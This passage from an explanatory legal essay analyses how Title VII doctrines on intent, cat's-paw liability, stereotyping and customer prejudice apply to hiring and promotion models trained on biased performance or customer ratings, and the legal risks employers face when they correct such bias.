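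The women have the better argument. Courts already hold employers liable for knowingly acting on their customers' prejudices, and it would be odd to excuse an employer for knowingly acting on its managers' prejudices. But this argument relies on an analogy to cases about open requests to discriminate, and a court could still decide that the firm's only motive was to save money.

Most employers know much less than this one. A firm may have noticed that women's average rating is 0.4 lower than men's without knowing why, or may have read that ratings in general contain some bias. If such knowledge proved intent, nearly every employer that uses performance reviews would be liable for intentional discrimination. A worker will probably need evidence that the employer knew the particular ratings it used were biased.

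This gives firms a reason not to check their ratings for bias. The firm that paid for the expert reassessment now has a document that could be used against it, while a firm that never checked can truthfully say it didn't know. Flake describes a clinic that lays off a doctor because of her low patient ratings without reading the comments, some of which were openly sexist. He asks whether the discrimination would still be unintentional if the clinic had avoided the comments for fear of what it would find.

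Flake proposes a negligence standard, under which an employer would be liable if it knew, or reasonably should have known, that the ratings were biased and did not respond reasonably. A large firm with a 0.4 gap and the staff to investigate it would have trouble defending a decision to do nothing. Courts already apply a similar standard when customers harass employees, but extending it to ratings would go well beyond Feeney.

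### A prejudiced supervisor and an unsuspecting employer

Sometimes only the supervisor who wrote the rating has a bad motive. In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), a hospital's vice president of human resources fired Vincent Staub, an Army reservist, after relying on accusations by his supervisors. Staub said they resented his military duties and wanted him gone. The vice president did not share their hostility, and the hospital argued that her independence protected it from liability.

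The Supreme Court disagreed. An employer is liable if a supervisor acts from a prohibited motive, intends the act to cause an adverse employment action, and the act proximately causes one. Lawyers call this *cat's paw* liability, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The case arose under a law protecting members of the armed forces, but the Court noted how similar that law is to Title VII.

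Staub applies well to a promotion model that uses the candidate's own rating as an input. Suppose a manager gives a woman 2 out of 5 because he doesn't want women promoted, and the model ranks her below the cut-off as a result. The manager had a discriminatory motive, intended the outcome and caused it. The employer can't defend itself by saying the model isn't prejudiced, just as the employer in Staub couldn't by saying the vice president wasn't.

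Liability based on a biased manager's intent is hard to apply to a hiring model. Suppose a manager underrates the women on his team in 2022 to deny them raises. In 2026, a model trained on his ratings and those of many other managers rejects a woman he has never heard of. He had a discriminatory motive, but he intended to harm his own subordinates, not her. Her lawyer could argue that in tort law, someone who swings at one person and hits another is still liable to the person he hit. A court would have to extend that idea to an applicant the manager never considered, years after he filled in the form.

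Establishing causation is still possible when thousands of ratings are pooled. The table shows what happens if some managers rate women one standard deviation too low and the rest rate them fairly, assuming all managers supervise similar teams.

| Share of managers who underrate women | Average penalty | Women who pass, per 1,000, when 20% of men do | Women who lose a place, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
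| None | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 198 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 178 | 22 |
| 4 in 10 | 0.40 | 120 | 80 |

As in a disparate impact case, an expert could retrain the model without the prejudiced managers' ratings and score the same applicants again. The expert could then identify individual women who passed only with the retrained model, although retraining also moves some applicants across the cut-off by chance.

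*Proximate* cause is harder to show, because it excludes connections that are too remote or indirect. Between the manager's review and the applicant's rejection, the firm chose a target, pooled the ratings and fitted a model. The applicant can answer that the firm built the model precisely so that old ratings would influence new decisions, and that under Staub a later decision breaks the causal chain only if it was of independent origin and unforeseeable. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the manager's intent.

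### Ratings shaped by stereotypes

Many managers who underrate women don't know they are doing it. Staub is of little use in these cases because it requires that the supervisor meant to cause harm. A worker may do better with section 703(m), which Congress added to Title VII in 1991. It makes an employment practice unlawful if race, color, religion, sex or national origin was "a motivating factor" for it, even if other factors also motivated it.

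The closest precedent is Thomas v. Eastman Kodak (1999), from the federal appeals court for the First Circuit. Kodak laid off the employees with the lowest review scores over three years, a mechanical rule much like a model's cut-off. Myrtle Thomas, a Black employee who was laid off, had seen her scores drop sharply under a new supervisor, who rated her below the white employees. The court let her claim go forward. It said she did not have to show that anyone had consciously considered race, because a decision that rests on "unthinking stereotypes or bias" can also be disparate treatment.

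The Supreme Court's language is less helpful to workers. Under the lead opinion in Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins (1989), sex is a motivating factor if an employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of decision, would include sex in a truthful answer. An employer that didn't know its ratings were biased would truthfully leave sex out. Flake believes courts increasingly expect a conscious decision, and he notes that most treat unintentional bias as a matter of disparate impact.

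The facts of Price Waterhouse suggest that using biased ratings can be disparate treatment. The accounting firm asked its partners for written comments on candidates for partnership. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates that year, and one partner recommended "a course at charm school". The firm relied on the comments as a whole without setting aside the stereotyped ones, and most of the justices agreed she had shown that sex played a part. An employer that feeds all its reviews into a model does something similar, although numerical scores rarely reveal a stereotype so plainly.

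Thomas and Hopkins were also challenging assessments of themselves, whereas an applicant would be challenging what managers had thought of other women. She can argue that the model applied those opinions to her because her record resembled those women's records, which is how the penalty b·P(G = 1 | X) works. But neither decision goes that far, so applying the theory to hiring models would extend existing law.

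If a court accepted the theory, section 703(m) would make causation easier to prove, but most women could get only limited remedies. Out of 1,000 women in the worked example, 120 pass, and on balance 80 more would have passed if the ratings had been fair. The other 800 would have failed anyway, but they might still show that sex was a motivating factor, since the model lowered their scores too. If the employer proves it would have rejected them regardless, they can't get damages or a job, only a declaration, an order against the practice and legal fees. Workers who sue over age don't have this option, because the federal age discrimination law requires them to prove that they would have succeeded if not for their age.

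Employers could also argue that the biased ratings are too old to sue over. In Ledbetter v. Goodyear (2007), Lilly Ledbetter said that sexist evaluations had kept her pay low for years. The Supreme Court ruled that she had sued too late, because her later paychecks only carried forward the effects of the old decisions. Congress reversed that result in 2009, but only for pay, so an employer could still say that any discrimination in its model happened when managers wrote their reviews, and that training on them was neutral. The obvious reply is that an applicant had nothing to sue over until the model rejected her.

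### Customers' prejudice

Courts have long held that customers' preferences generally do not excuse discrimination by an employer. Pan American World Airways hired only women as flight attendants and said its passengers overwhelmingly preferred them. In Diaz v. Pan American (1971), the Fifth Circuit held that this violated Title VII, because overcoming such preferences was a large part of the law's purpose. In Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center (2010), a nursing home gave a Black employee different duties because some residents refused care from Black staff. The Seventh Circuit ruled that a wish to satisfy customers' racial preferences is no defense.

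Courts have sometimes made narrow exceptions for customers' preferences about sex, for reasons of privacy or safety. Flake cites a ruling that let the Transportation Security Administration reserve a third of its screening jobs for women, because passengers cooperate more with a pat-down by someone of their own sex. Title VII has an exception for jobs that genuinely require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but none for race.

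In all these cases the employer knew what its customers wanted, but a passenger who gives a driver one star doesn't say why. The employer's position, as Restaurant Dive summarizes it, is that a company that applies customer reviews to all its workers in the same way has no discriminatory motive of its own. That argument weakens once the company knows the reviews are biased and uses them anyway.

Kleinberg and colleagues would go further. They describe an algorithm that selects salespeople to maximize sales and ends up favoring white applicants because customers buy more from them. They call this disparate treatment even if nobody gave the algorithm information about race. This example may be the best clue to what they meant by "certain assumptions", but it is hard to reconcile with another passage, where they say that a model's use of a proxy for race matters more obviously for disparate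 impact than for disparate treatment. They cite no decision about an algorithm to support calling the sales example disparate treatment, and a court that follows Feeney would ask whether the firm was aware of its customers' prejudice.

The footnote in which the Office of Legal Counsel calls decisions based on customers' racial preferences intentional discrimination is also broad. Read literally, it would cover a model trained on prejudiced star ratings, even if the company didn't know about the prejudice. But the rest of the footnote explains why an employer can't defend race-based decisions by saying that diversity is good for business, so the office probably had in mind an employer that sets out to satisfy a known preference. Either way, the opinion doesn't bind courts, though the federal government would find it awkward to contradict it.

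In *Discrimination by Algorithm*, the law professor Keith Cunningham-Parmeter proposes a way to hold companies liable without proof of what they knew. If a low average rating automatically gets a worker fired, he calls the customers *action managers*, because the company has given them the power to fire. The company would then be strictly liable for their discrimination, as it is when a supervisor fires someone because of race. If customers only offer opinions, he calls them *advisory clients*, and the company would be liable only when a biased rating motivated its own decision.

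The two drivers who averaged 4.66 and 4.58 stars gave identical service. If a few passengers' racial prejudice caused the difference and the company automatically removes drivers below 4.6, this proposal would make the company liable for removing the second driver, provided that Title VII covers drivers at all. If the same ratings were used to train a hiring model, the passengers would be closer to advisory clients, because they have no power over applicants.

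The proposal depends on treating a customer as the company's agent. Title VII makes employers answerable for "any agent", and the company designs the rating system and decides the consequences of a low score. But an agent normally acts on someone's behalf and under that person's control, while passengers rate drivers for their own reasons. Cunningham-Parmeter's alternative argument is more convincing. A company can become responsible for an act by *ratifying* it, which means accepting its benefits while knowing the facts or deliberately avoiding them. He argues that a company that acts on customers' ratings but refuses to look for patterns of bias is willfully ignorant. Accepting this argument would also remove some of the advantage a firm gains by not testing for bias.

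Flake found no published ruling on biased customer feedback by the end of 2017, and both he and Cunningham-Parmeter proposed rules for courts to adopt. OnLabor's *Beyond Misclassification* argues that companies' rote reliance on biased ratings exposes a weakness in a law that focuses so heavily on intent. It adds that courts have enforced the limits of intent less strictly than people sometimes realize.

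### When the correction is disparate treatment

An employer that tries to remove the bias can face a disparate treatment claim from people disadvantaged by the correction. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone describes a dilemma in which employers must consider group membership to avoid disparate impact but ignore it to avoid disparate treatment.

Under section 703(l) of Title VII, also added in 1991, an employer selecting people for jobs or promotion may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to stop race norming, in which public employment offices ranked each applicant only against others of the same racial group. If a selection model counts as a test, the firm can't make the simplest correction, such as adding points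 to women's scores or giving women a lower cut-off, even when it can prove that their scores are too low.

It is less clear whether section 703(l) prohibits adding 0.4 to the ratings of women who already work at the firm and then training a model on the result. The firm can argue that it altered no applicant's score, since the people whose ratings it changed aren't candidates and every applicant faces the same formula and cut-off. A rejected man can argue that the firm changed ratings by sex to change who passes, and so indirectly altered the results. The firm's reading fits the section's words better, but the man could still sue under the general ban on disparate treatment. Reweighting past workers by sex and Cofone's proposal to alter the training data raise the same question. The risk is greater in a promotion model that uses each candidate's last rating, because the firm would be raising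 candidates' own ratings.

Giving the model each person's sex so it can correct for biased input ratings creates a more direct problem. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine managers who rate men informatively but give every woman the lowest possible score. A model that predicts sales would then use men's ratings and ignore women's, so the same rating would count differently depending on a person's sex. Dropping the ratings for everyone avoids this but loses useful information about the men.

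Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) shows the legal risk an employer takes when it discards test results after seeing them. New Haven gave firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, as did 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. All ten people eligible for immediate promotion were white. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and firefighters who had expected promotion sued.

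The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. The majority treated the city's decision as race-based and said fear of a lawsuit could justify it only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would be liable. A large gap in pass rates was not enough without strong evidence that the exams weren't job related or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

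Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the firm in the worked example. The model passes 200 men and 120 women, and the firm tells them they have interviews. It then notices the impact ratio of 0.60, cancels the list and gives the 320 interviews to the applicants whom a corrected model ranks highest, about 160 men and 160 women. About 40 fewer men now have interviews. If the firm's only evidence is the ratio, its position is much like New Haven's. The expert reassessment would help the firm's case considerably, because it suggests that the ratings, and therefore the model, don't measure job performance properly.

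Barocas and Selbst read Ricci to mean that an employer needs this strong evidence before it can correct a model already in use. Kim thinks they overstate the obstacle. The firefighters in Ricci had prepared for an exam the city had announced. One had hired someone to record the study materials because he was dyslexic, and another had given up a part-time job. Applicants who face a hiring model usually can't prepare because they don't know what it measures. They also aren't entitled to have an employer use a particular model. Kim's distinction applies well when a firm replaces a model before the next round of hiring, but less well to the 40 men, because they had already been promised interviews.

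Kim also cites the Ricci majority's statement that employers may consider, before using a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that changes its target from ratings to sales for everyone, before any applicant has a score, seems to be doing that. It doesn't need data on anyone's sex to calculate a score, although it will have used such data to test the old ratings.

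The Office of Legal Counsel is more hostile to such changes. It considers even a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if the employer takes it to alter the racial balance. One authority it cites is a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case, and such dissents have no force as precedent. Still, its position follows from applying Feeney's test in both directions. A firm that tries five targets and keeps the one with the best impact ratio has arguably chosen it "because of" its effect on a group. The firm would have a good answer if it instead dropped managers' ratings because blind experts found them inaccurate, since it would have chosen the new target to measure performance better.

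The same reasoning favors corrections based on the rater rather than the worker's group. If tests show that certain managers' ratings are unreliable, the firm can discard all of those managers' ratings of both men and women. This will not remove any prejudice that all the managers share.

Men who sue over a correction to biased ratings now face the same legal standard as women who sue over the original ratings. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman employed by Ohio's youth services department, said she lost a promotion and then her position to gay colleagues. Some lower courts had required majority-group plaintiffs to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. The Court didn't decide whether any correction of biased data is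 lawful, but its ruling made corrections easier to challenge where courts had applied the extra test.

### The records that would decide a case

Most of these disputes are about what the firm did and why, which its files may show. The table lists the evidence a court would need.

| Allegation | How far courts have gone | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm chose ratings to keep women out | Accepted in principle | Every target considered, its impact ratio, and the reasons people gave at the time |
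| The firm knew the ratings were biased | Accepted for customers' open preferences; an analogy for hidden bias | Tests of the ratings, complaints, comments that came with the scores |
| A supervisor acted from prejudice | Accepted for a worker's own review; an extension for applicants | Each rating with its author, plus the data and code for retraining without it |
| Raters relied on stereotypes | Accepted by the First Circuit for a worker's own reviews; an extension for applicants | Written comments, and ratings before and after a change of manager |
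| Customers acted as the firm's agents | Scholars' proposal | Each customer's ratings, the workers' groups, and the rule for removing workers |
| The correction discriminated | Accepted for altered test scores, and for discarding results without strong evidence | Labels before and after, the reason for the change, and its date |

The dates of documents matter most when a firm corrects its ratings. A memo explaining why the ratings are inaccurate is much more persuasive if it dates from before the firm knew which applicants would gain from the correction.

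Platforms often hold the most useful evidence of customers' bias but don't examine it. Cunningham-Parmeter describes a delivery customer who gives women one star and men higher ratings over dozens of orders. The company could see the pattern in its data, but drivers on many platforms see only their average rating. When he wrote, Uber could link each rating to the passenger who gave it, but it didn't record its drivers' race, so it couldn't check whether that passenger rated Black drivers lower.
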